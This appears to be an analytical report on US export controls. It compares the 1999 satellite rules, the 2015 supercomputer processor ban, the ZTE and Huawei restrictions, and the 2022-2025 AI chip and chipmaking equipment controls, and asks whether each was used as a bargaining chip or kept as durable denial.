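American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996-98, before the change, to 41% in 2002-05. The bureau and an Air Force laboratory published those figures in 2007, along with an estimate that the rules had cost American companies an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. SpaceNews reported that smaller suppliers, which made many of the parts, suffered most because they relied on exports to help pay for research.

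A much larger survey in 2012-13 asked 3,780 organisations about their business. Of the 995 that used the export control system for space products, 35% had lost sales because of it. They put their combined losses at between $988 million and $2 billion over four years. Most of those companies had lost less than $2 million each, while two put their losses above $100 million. According to 128 organisations, the controls had also helped to create foreign competitors or product lines. One explained that European customers asked local suppliers to design equivalents of its products, which the suppliers then sold in the United States as well.

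European companies advertised satellites built without American parts as "ITAR-free". Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian manufacturer, built one called Chinasat 6B for a Chinese operator, and a Chinese rocket launched it in 2007. But some parts in the company's ITAR-free satellites turned out to be covered by ITAR, and in 2013 it blamed its American suppliers. Even after a decade, European manufacturers had not entirely managed to do without American parts.

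The drop from 63% to 41% overstates the rules' effect. American manufacturers did exceptionally well in the late 1990s, when they were building large fleets of satellites for new telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Several of those ventures soon went bankrupt, and commercial orders fell when the telecommunications boom ended. European manufacturers also had decades of experience and government support before 1999. American companies would have lost some of their share even without the rules, though nobody can say how much.

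The surveys have weaknesses too. They relied on companies' own estimates, and companies that export have an interest in lighter rules. The 2012-13 survey listed eight kinds of harm to choose from and no benefits. The bureau also had an interest in the outcome, because the reform it was assessing would move satellites from the State Department's list to its own. Still, the complaints about replaced parts are specific and come from many companies, and foreign companies are unlikely to have advertised ITAR-free products unless buyers wanted them. American suppliers did lose customers because of the rules, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

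#### What the reform kept

The Obama administration began to review export controls in 2009 but could not move satellites out of the munitions rules until Congress allowed it in early 2013. The Defense Department then went through the list. An item stayed under the munitions rules if it was inherently military, or if it offered a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from the United States. Most commercial satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to Commerce Department control in 2014, and close allies could receive many of them without a licence. The Office of Space Commerce records a later round of rules meant to make the American industry more competitive.

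The law that allowed the reform also required a policy of denial for satellite exports to China. Congress therefore removed the burden on allies but kept the restriction on China, which had prompted the rules. Washington abandoned only part of the control, although the satellite case is usually described as one that it had to drop entirely.

That restriction probably met its narrow aim. American-built satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets, so American engineers no longer had a reason to help investigate Chinese launch failures. China could still buy satellites from Europe, and it built its own, as it had since 1970. The restriction backfired on American suppliers, mainly because it also limited sales to countries that Washington did not want to weaken.

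### Supercomputer processors, 2015

In 2013 China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer. The National University of Defense Technology had built it for a centre in Guangzhou, using tens of thousands of Intel processors, and planned to upgrade it with newer ones. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply the project, then refused Intel's application for one.

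In February 2015 BIS added the university and three supercomputing centres, in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin, to the Entity List. BIS said it believed the university's machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. The stated purpose was to deny technology for military use. Washington asked China for nothing in return, and no election was an obvious cause.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, topped the world ranking. It reached 93 petaflops, or 93 thousand trillion calculations a second, on the standard test, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Its 40,960 processors were all designed in China. Commentators concluded that the ban had pushed China into making its own processors.

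But the timing doesn't fit. TaihuLight debuted only 16 months after the listing, and 22 months after the Commerce Department's first notice to Intel. Designing and manufacturing a new processor, then building a machine with 40,000 of them, normally takes longer. The processor's designers had also been working on the ShenWei family since the mid-2000s. In 2011, four years before the ban, China had installed Sunway BlueLight, a supercomputer with about 8,700 ShenWei processors, in Jinan.

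TaihuLight also came from a different group. A national research centre for parallel computing developed it for a site in Wuxi, and neither the centre nor the site was on the 2015 list. The two teams competed for state money and prestige, and the Wuxi team had chosen Chinese processors while Intel's were still available.

The better test is the defence university, which lost its supplier. It replaced Intel's accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, with its own Matrix-2000. The upgrade had been due in 2015, but the finished machine did not enter the world ranking until 2018, at 61 petaflops, and it still used older Intel chips as its main processors. Even here, the ban only partly explains the new accelerator, because the university had been designing chips for years and presented this one in public just a few months after the listing. The ban seems to have delayed the machine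 and led the university to use an existing Chinese design where it would otherwise have used an Intel chip.

A ban can still expand or speed up existing work. The Matrix-2000 is a plausible example of this, but TaihuLight is not, because its design must have been well advanced when the ban came.

TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggested. It excelled at the fast arithmetic that the standard test measures. But on another test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory, it reached about 0.4 petaflops, less than the older Tianhe-2. The Chinese processors were therefore no better than the Intel ones for some scientific work.

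Intel did not lose its market either. The ban covered four organisations, and other Chinese customers kept buying. In mid-2016 about nine in ten of the world's 500 fastest computers contained Intel processors, including most of the Chinese ones. Intel mainly lost the upgrade sale and any later orders the four organisations would have placed.

After TaihuLight, Washington added restrictions instead of reopening sales. In 2021 the Biden administration put the Wuxi centre and the designers of the ShenWei processors on the Entity List, six years after the Obama administration had listed the first four organisations. Over those six years the target shifted from buyers of American chips to designers of Chinese ones, as would be expected if the aim was denial.

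### Which lessons apply to AI chips

The grain embargo failed mainly because many other countries sold grain, and Argentine corn could replace American corn as animal feed. AI developers cannot switch chips as easily, because there are few rival makers and software is often written for a particular maker's products. Satellites fall between these two cases, because Europe had an established industry but needed years to design satellites without American parts.

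| | Grain, 1980 | Satellites, 1999 | Processors, 2015 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources | Many countries | European manufacturers | Chinese designers already at work | Few outside the United States and its allies, apart from Chinese designers |
| Buyers restricted | Soviet Union | All foreign buyers, allies included | Four Chinese organisations | Chiefly China |
| Restrictions on making a substitute | None | Controls on American parts | Few aimed at chip production | Controls on equipment, memory and foreign factories |

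The difference in the last row weakens the comparison with TaihuLight. In 2015 Washington refused to sell a finished processor but did little to stop China from designing and manufacturing another. Under the later controls, a country with good designers may be unable to get its designs made in quantity, and quantity matters more for AI. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors, while the largest AI data centres use hundreds of thousands. A state laboratory seeking independence can also accept a processor that is expensive or awkward to program, whereas a company selling AI services has to compete on cost.

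As with TaihuLight's processor, a Chinese chip that appears after a restriction may have been in development long before it.

Cooperation among suppliers matters for chips as it did for grain, although Washington has fewer governments to persuade. Carter's officials got informal promises from the main exporters, but Argentine traders still sold to Moscow. The equivalent risk for chips is that the Netherlands or Japan lets its toolmakers sell China what American companies cannot. China would then get the equipment, and American toolmakers would lose the sale.

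Smuggling is another shared problem. American officials could watch ships sailing directly to Soviet ports, but they could not follow grain once it had been unloaded at a foreign port and mixed with other grain. The agriculture secretary expected about 3 million tonnes to get through, and by the end of 1980 investigators had looked into 15 suspected cases without proving one. Chips are easier to identify than corn, but they are small and valuable, so a smuggler can move a great deal of computing power in a few crates. Remote access to chips requires no shipment.

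The satellite rules are the closest guide to how export controls can harm the country that imposes them. American companies lost customers in allied countries because those customers feared delays and American vetoes over their own exports. Controls that apply mainly to China avoid much of this problem, but the foreign direct product rule brings it back for companies in allied countries. Those companies still have a reason to remove American parts, but doing so is much harder in a chip factory than in a satellite, so they will need longer to escape the rule.

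The cumulative effect that the farmdoc daily economists suspected could also apply to chips. Washington imposed the short embargoes of the 1970s to hold down food prices at home, not to punish anyone, but foreign buyers still lost access to American grain and had reason to look for other suppliers. Repeatedly stopping and restarting chip sales could give Chinese companies the same reason, whatever the purpose of each decision.

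## ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, but lifted it after three months. In May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, and in 2020 it extended those restrictions to chips made in foreign factories. Donald Trump, who was president throughout, said both companies could be part of a trade deal with China.

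### The ban on ZTE

ZTE had built telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo, and had shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also imposed a denial order, which forbids anyone from supplying a company with goods covered by American export rules, but suspended it on condition that for seven years ZTE broke no more rules and answered questions truthfully.

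ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for details. ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees, according to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE argued that lying about bonuses would have been irrational when a ban "would effectively destroy the Company". BIS activated the ban on 15 April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described this as a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

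American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's phone chips, according to JD Supra. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased", according to DW's *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE fears collapse* (2018). Chinese officials had already objected to the ban during trade talks in Beijing.

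On 13 May, Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. He wrote "Too many jobs in China lost" and said he had instructed the Commerce Department to "get it done" (Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). The next day he tweeted that this was "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China" and mentioned his personal relationship with Xi (quoted in Los Angeles Times (2018)). A month earlier, Commerce had denied any connection with trade.

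The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by WBUR (2018), reported that Trump's first tweet surprised many of his advisers and came without any discussion among the departments. It named Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who was leading talks with China, as the key figure in the ZTE negotiations. The two governments were discussing relief for ZTE alongside China's tariffs on American farm goods.

### What the settlement bought

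Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had already paid. It replaced its board and senior leadership, and agreed to host a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. The settlement also included a new ban, suspended like the earlier one, covering the same ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). The ban already in force ended in July, once the escrow money had arrived, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018).

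The penalty on ZTE was severe punishment for breaking export rules, but it is hard to say what Washington gained from Beijing in the deal. ZTE paid the fine, and the Chinese government made no known concession. "It's all quid but no quo," said James Lewis, a former Commerce official, in Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* (2018). He said Washington could have asked China to approve Qualcomm's purchase of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. China withheld its approval, and Qualcomm gave up in late July. China had also imposed a 25% tariff on American soybeans on 6 July, a week before Commerce lifted the ban on ZTE.

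Trump may have wanted something less tangible. He was seeking Chinese cooperation over North Korea at the time, according to Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018), and trade talks were continuing. He may have valued China's willingness to keep talking, but nobody can show that it depended on ZTE.

### How the Senate failed to restore the ban

Senators from both parties tried to stop the deal. In May the Senate Banking Committee voted 23-2 for an amendment by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat. It would have barred the president from easing the penalties until he showed that ZTE had obeyed American law for a year and was cooperating with investigators, FreightWaves reported. After the settlement, Van Hollen and the Republican Tom Cotton proposed a stronger version for the annual defence bill. It would automatically restore the ban if the administration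 lifted it before the bill became law, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Van Hollen's office.

The Senate passed the defence bill with this provision by 85 votes to 10. Since senators were voting on the whole bill, the margin doesn't measure support for the ZTE ban. The House version only stopped government agencies and contractors from doing business with ZTE, and in July negotiators from the two chambers adopted that approach.

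In Foreign Policy, congressional sources attributed the retreat to heavy White House lobbying against the ban. Axios reported that House Republicans also did not want to undercut Trump during trade talks. Marco Rubio, a Republican senator who wanted to put ZTE out of business, said his colleagues had given way in exchange for stronger screening of foreign investment, according to AFP's *US Senate Republicans drop bid to block Trump's ZTE deal* (2018).

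ZTE's fine also made the president's deal harder to undo, because restoring the ban would have cost the Treasury the money from the settlement. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate that negotiators would have had to find a billion dollars in military programmes to replace it. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) includes his speech and Van Hollen's complaint that ZTE had spent $1.3 million on lobbying in a couple of months. One of Foreign Policy's sources accepted that the budget estimate was real but thought Democrats had used it as cover.

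The Senate approved the final bill by 87 votes to 10 on 1 August. Rubio, who voted against it, asked how Congress would ever take on Huawei if it could not take on ZTE. The bill barred the federal government from buying equipment from either company. It also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the executive permanent authority over export controls. Congress had removed from the bill a limit on using that authority.

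### Huawei: listed, offered and left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in China and other countries on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, days after trade talks broke down and Trump raised tariffs. The listing applied to everything covered by American export rules, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a 13-count indictment, which accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran among other crimes, as an example of conduct contrary to American security and foreign policy.

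Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones already in use without applying individually. The licence was for 90 days, but BIS renewed it several times before letting it expire in August 2020. The renewals are weak evidence of bargaining, because they also protected Huawei's customers, including small rural American telephone companies. Meanwhile, BIS added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the list in August 2019.

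Trump was more open about bargaining. On 23 May 2019, a week after the listing, he called Huawei "very dangerous" but said he could "imagine Huawei being possibly included in some form" in a trade deal (The Japan Times, 2019). He was speaking at a White House event with farmers, where his administration announced $16 billion in aid for those hurt by the trade dispute (Zumbrun and Mauldin, 2019).

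On 29 June 2019 Trump met Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka. Afterwards he said that American companies could sell Huawei equipment that posed no "great national emergency problem", and agreed to hold off on new tariffs, as MLex's *US-China trade truce includes Huawei reprieve, no additional tariffs* (2019) reported. The South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump 'ready to lift US ban' on selling equipment* quoted him as saying that he would leave the larger question of Huawei until the end of the trade talks. This offered China some sales immediately and possibly more later. But Huawei stayed on the Entity List, so companies still had to apply for licences, and BIS did not begin granting them until November.

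The talks ended without a decision on Huawei, and on 15 January 2020 China signed an agreement with the United States that left the company restricted. China promised to buy large amounts of American goods, including farm products that Trump valued at $40 billion to $50 billion in a speech to the American Farm Bureau that month. Washington reduced some tariffs and cancelled others it had planned.

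### The 2020 rules

The 2019 listing covered American goods but not most of the chips that Huawei designed and TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019 despite the restrictions.

In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) changed the foreign direct product rule to close this gap. The bureau marked Huawei and its listed affiliates with a footnote on the Entity List. A foreign factory subject to the rule now needed a licence for a chip designed by Huawei if it knew the chip was going to one of the marked companies. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as the phone processors of Taiwan's MediaTek. In August the bureau closed that route too by applying the rule regardless of who had designed the chip.

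TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei had stockpiled chips before the deadline, and in November it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that Honor could buy parts freely. Huawei later turned to Chinese factories to make its AI chips. The May and August rules came with no conditions that Huawei or Beijing could meet to have them lifted.

### Why ZTE was spared and Huawei was not

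The charges explain little of the difference in treatment. American authorities accused both companies of breaking sanctions on Iran, and Huawei denied wrongdoing. On the evidence then available, ZTE had the worse record, since it had admitted the violations and had lied to investigators after an earlier settlement.

The legal form of each control mattered more. The ZTE ban was a penalty for past conduct, so Commerce could replace it with another penalty and present the result as firm enforcement. Rubio told the Senate that the fine and monitoring would have been enough if sanctions had been the only issue, but that they could not stop ZTE from building spying tools into telephone networks. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List to reduce a continuing risk, which is harder to settle with a fine. The procedure also differed, because a committee drawn from several departments can add a company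 to the list by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The president could still have told every department to agree.

After its defeat over ZTE, Congress made it harder to remove Huawei from the Entity List. The defence bill that Trump signed in December 2019 barred Commerce from doing so until the department certified, among other things, that the company had resolved the sanctions charges. The administration could therefore no longer quickly delist Huawei as part of a trade deal. It could still have approved sales to the company as a favour to Beijing, because Congress did not forbid licences.

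China also needed relief more urgently for ZTE, which had almost stopped operating, than for Huawei, which was still growing. American officials who wanted to weaken Huawei saw that growth as a reason to tighten the controls.

The trade talks help explain the timing. In May 2018 they were at an early stage, and Trump wanted them to continue. By May 2020 he had his agreement, so he had less to gain by offering concessions on Huawei. But the agreement alone did not lead to the tougher rules. In February 2020, a month after signing it, Trump publicly complained about national security being used as an excuse to stop foreigners from buying American products. BIS issued the first of the new rules three months later.

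Trump turned hostile towards China over the coronavirus and based part of his campaign on the argument that he would be tougher on Beijing than Joe Biden, according to The Washington Times (2020). Officials had been working on the chip rule before the pandemic, so the idea did not come from the pandemic. The pandemic probably made Trump more willing to approve the rule, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the campaign, which was already under way.

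### Bolton's account

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019, believed the 2020 election had mattered much earlier. In his memoir *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), he described the leniency towards ZTE and an offer to drop the criminal case against Huawei as personal gestures to Xi. The offer was meant to help secure a trade deal, which Bolton thought "was primarily about getting Trump re-elected in 2020" (quoted in Capacity Media, *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump's response to Huawei and ZTE*).

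Bolton wrote that Trump told Xi in a June 2019 phone call that a trade deal would help Trump politically, according to Reason. In Osaka later that month, Bolton wrote, Trump was "pleading with Xi to ensure he'd win" and stressed how much farmers and Chinese purchases of soybeans and wheat mattered to the election (The New York Times, 2020).

Trump called Bolton a liar, according to WHYY's *Bolton*. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative, who had attended the Osaka meeting, told a Senate committee that Trump had made no such request. Trump had forced Bolton out and Bolton had a book to sell, while Lighthizer still worked for Trump.

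Other evidence supports part of Bolton's account. Trump publicly linked both companies to the trade deal, and The Wall Street Journal reported the connection between ZTE and farm tariffs two years before the memoir appeared. But Bolton is the main source for the claim that Trump was thinking of his re-election. Even in Bolton's account, as summarised by The Washington Times, Trump gave up a threatened tariff increase in Osaka while asking for farm purchases, which is weaker evidence of an exchange involving Huawei.

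Good Authority, a political science site, argued that no evidence had emerged that Trump made concessions on ZTE for personal political advantage, and that he more likely made them to keep China in the trade talks. The two motives are compatible, because a trade deal that increased soybean exports could win him farmers' votes. If Trump was thinking of votes, he could also have had reason to seek a deal for farmers in 2019 and then to be tougher on China once he had signed it.

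### The six questions

The ZTE ban began as law enforcement and became a bargaining tactic. The Huawei restrictions became durable policy, even though Trump had offered to negotiate over them. It is not known whether he would have given them up in 2019 for a larger Chinese concession.

| Question | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| What was the stated aim? | To punish false statements and breaches of a settlement | To reduce a risk to national security and foreign policy |
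| Did Washington offer or exchange it? | Trump tied relief to the trade deal, and Commerce lifted the ban | Trump offered to negotiate in May and June 2019, but the final agreement left Huawei out |
| What did Washington receive? | $1.4 billion, new management and monitoring from ZTE; no known concession from Beijing | No known concession for easing the restrictions |
| How long did it last? | About three months | Beyond the change of president in January 2021, after tightening in 2020 |
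| What election or domestic pressure was near? | The 2018 midterms, farm tariffs and opposition in the Senate | Farm-state votes in 2019, then the pandemic and a campaign in which Trump promised toughness |
| What did the target do? | ZTE paid and changed its leaders; Beijing sought relief but did not approve Qualcomm's purchase of NXP | Huawei stockpiled chips and sold Honor; Beijing announced a blacklist of its own in May 2019 |

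## The rules of October 2022 and their tightening up to January 2025

The Huawei rules of 2020 cut off one company and its affiliates. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to all of China. It tightened the rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, with the last change coming five days before it left office.

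### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the first rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the change of aim in a speech in Washington. Earlier governments had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

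The two aims produce different rules. Suppose the best chips double in speed every two years. A buyer kept two generations behind always has chips a quarter as fast as the best. If Washington instead freezes the limit at today's best chip, the buyer's chips will be a quarter as fast as the best after four years, an eighth after six and a sixteenth after eight.

Sullivan's phrase "new strategic asset" came from a passage about Russia, which had faced severe technology restrictions since its invasion of Ukraine that year. He argued that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and eventually weaken its forces if governments made them "robust, durable, and comprehensive". He did not mention anything an adversary could do to have them lifted.

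### What the October 2022 rules covered

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips, which constantly pass results to each other.

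The rules also covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a large house. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included the defence university and the three computing centres that BIS had listed in 2015, and the designers of the ShenWei processors.

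The equipment controls covered certain advanced machines sent anywhere in China. They also covered any item subject to American export rules if the seller knew it would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Suppliers also needed a licence to help Chinese companies develop their own chipmaking tools.

The last part required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved were outside American control. An American engineer, for example, could not service a foreign-made machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory without a licence. Within days, American toolmakers were withdrawing staff from Chinese plants.

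BIS would presume denial of most license applications, but would review case by case those for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or close allies, such as the South Korean memory makers. The equipment controls took effect on the day BIS announced them and the chip controls two weeks later, without prior public comment. BIS justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance, and set no condition for lifting them.

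### How Nvidia fitted the test, and how BIS replaced it

Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in China was the A100. A month after the rules came out, the company confirmed that it was selling a substitute, the A800, which could do as many calculations per second but had slower connections to other chips.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion |
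| Performance score (312 × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Connection speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 test | Yes | No |
| Licence needed for China under the 2023 test | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia expected the restrictions to affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter, so it had good reason to offer a substitute. *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quoted an analyst who considered the substitute's slower connections between chips a clear downgrade for data centres with thousands of them. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or calculate while they wait for it. A year later BIS concluded that chips designed to fit the rules could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET reported.

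In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the connection-speed test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 and A800 measure 826 square millimetres, which gives them a density of about 6.04. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the density threshold with capturing the A800 and its successor, the H800, although both chips already scored above 4,800.

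The density threshold was more useful against future designs. If Nvidia had split the A800 into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have remained 6.04. An older chip with the same score spread over the full 826 square millimetres has a density of about 2, and BIS did not restrict such chips. Chips between these limits fell under a lighter procedure that required the seller to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China.

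BIS also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop companies from passing chips on to China. It would presume approval of licence applications for most buyers in those countries. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever it bought the chips, so Alibaba could no longer equip a subsidiary in Germany or Saudi Arabia without one.

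### Memory, equipment and foundries

By late 2024 BIS was paying more attention to the chips that China might make itself. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) said China had responded to the equipment controls by building more factories and funding domestic toolmakers. On 2 December BIS restricted 24 more types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including many of those toolmakers. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said the measures were meant to slow China's development of AI with military uses and impair its development of a domestic chip industry.

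The December rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside an AI processor to keep it supplied with data. A Chinese factory that could make the processor still needed the memory, and nearly all of it came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. BIS set the limit at two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024), low enough to cover all such memory then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to the South Korean suppliers.

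BIS extended its controls over foreign chipmaking equipment so that a single American chip in a machine could be enough to require a licence. The usual threshold had been 25% American content, as The Decoder noted.

On 15 January 2025 BIS issued a rule for foundries, which are contract chipmakers such as TSMC. Foundries could not easily tell from a design file whether a chip exceeded the limits, and mostly relied on what their customers told them. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Under the new rule, a foundry had to treat an advanced chip as restricted unless BIS trusted the chip's designer, or the foundry or an approved packaging company verified that the finished chip had few enough transistors. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry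 Due Diligence* (2025) also announced that Sophgo had been added to the Entity List, and said the changes were needed to close loopholes and keep the controls "durable".

BIS had released the AI Diffusion Rule two days earlier. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of certain unpublished AI models, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explained. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Eighteen allies and partners could still buy chips with few restrictions, while most other countries faced limits on quantity. The rule was partly meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries, but it also restricted many governments friendly to the United States. Exporters had 120 days to comply.

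### How Japan and the Netherlands joined

The United States imposed its equipment controls alone in October 2022. American companies lost sales immediately, while Japanese and Dutch competitors could still supply many similar machines. Washington had already persuaded the Dutch government to withhold ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and now wanted it to restrict the next most advanced ones too.

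The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules. In October 2023 Washington used its own rules to restrict some older ASML machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for them.

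Washington combined persuasion with pressure. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described the foreign direct product rule as "forcing de facto compliance" by other countries. But when BIS introduced a version of the rule for equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries. Their governments could therefore control their own exports without American officials reviewing each sale.

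Allies have less reason to cooperate if they think Washington will trade away the controls. The Dutch government asked ASML to give up sales to one of its largest markets and accepted the risk of Chinese retaliation. It would get a security benefit only if the other suppliers kept their restrictions too. If Washington then lifted its own controls in return for soybean purchases, American farmers would gain sales at ASML's expense, and China would have the equipment anyway. A government that expects this is better off delaying its own controls or demanding a share of whatever China offers in return. Dutch and Japanese ministers also have to justify their restrictions at home on security grounds, which is difficult if American officials call theirs negotiable.

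### Whether Beijing could have bought relief

Biden officials are not known to have offered Beijing relief from the chip rules. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said during a visit to China in August 2023 that Chinese officials had asked her to loosen export controls, and that she had refused because the United States does not negotiate over national security. The two governments did set up regular meetings on export control enforcement, which she described as a way to explain the rules and avoid misunderstandings.

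The Biden administration bargained with at least one export restriction, but it kept the chip rules out of its bargaining. In November 2023 it took a forensic science institute run by China's police ministry off the Entity List, where the Trump administration had placed it in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. In return, Beijing agreed to resume cooperation against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

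Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's approach to China was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict. On that account, the talks were meant to make the competition safer and did not require concessions on chips. There may have been private offers that never became public, but the rules became stricter after each round of high-level talks.

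### How durable the denial was

The case that the controls were a durable policy of denial rests on how BIS responded to events. It changed the limit after Nvidia designed a chip that fell just under it. When Chinese companies tried to replace foreign equipment, BIS restricted the suppliers and parts they needed. In July 2023 China announced export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but BIS still tightened its rules three months later. It issued the last three sets of rules after the Democrats had lost the 2024 election, when Biden's officials had no time left to trade them for concessions.

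There is little sign that the midterm elections determined the timing of the October 2022 rules, which came a month before the vote. BIS had already told Nvidia in August that it would need licences for the A100.

Commercial concerns still limited what the rules denied China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or unduly interfere with trade. The rules' test of chip connection speed left Nvidia a large market in China for a year, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

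#### Gaps and stockpiles

When critics asked for more notice, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. But the yearly revisions gave them longer than six months. Chinese companies could buy the A800 for about a year, and the faster H800 for several months. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on their stockpiles after the 2023 revision.

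Chinese buyers also appear to have stockpiled equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 46% in the third quarter of 2023, as the Dutch controls were coming into force. ASML attributed the rise to older orders it was only then able to fill, so stockpiling probably explains only part of it.

Buyers could also anticipate the next revision, which gave them good reason to order extra stock of products they expected to become unavailable. The law firm Wiley suggested in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) that annual tightening might become regular, and officials expected yearly updates.

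Each revision also left gaps. The 2023 rules still let Chinese companies rent restricted chips from foreign cloud providers. Nvidia responded to the new test with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its low density would have needed even the lighter procedure. These gaps made the controls less effective, but they are not evidence of bargaining, since Washington asked for nothing in exchange for leaving them open.

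#### Rules that a successor could undo

Biden's officials made all these rules by executive action, so the next administration could undo them just as quickly. In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS formally repealed the rule in late 2026.

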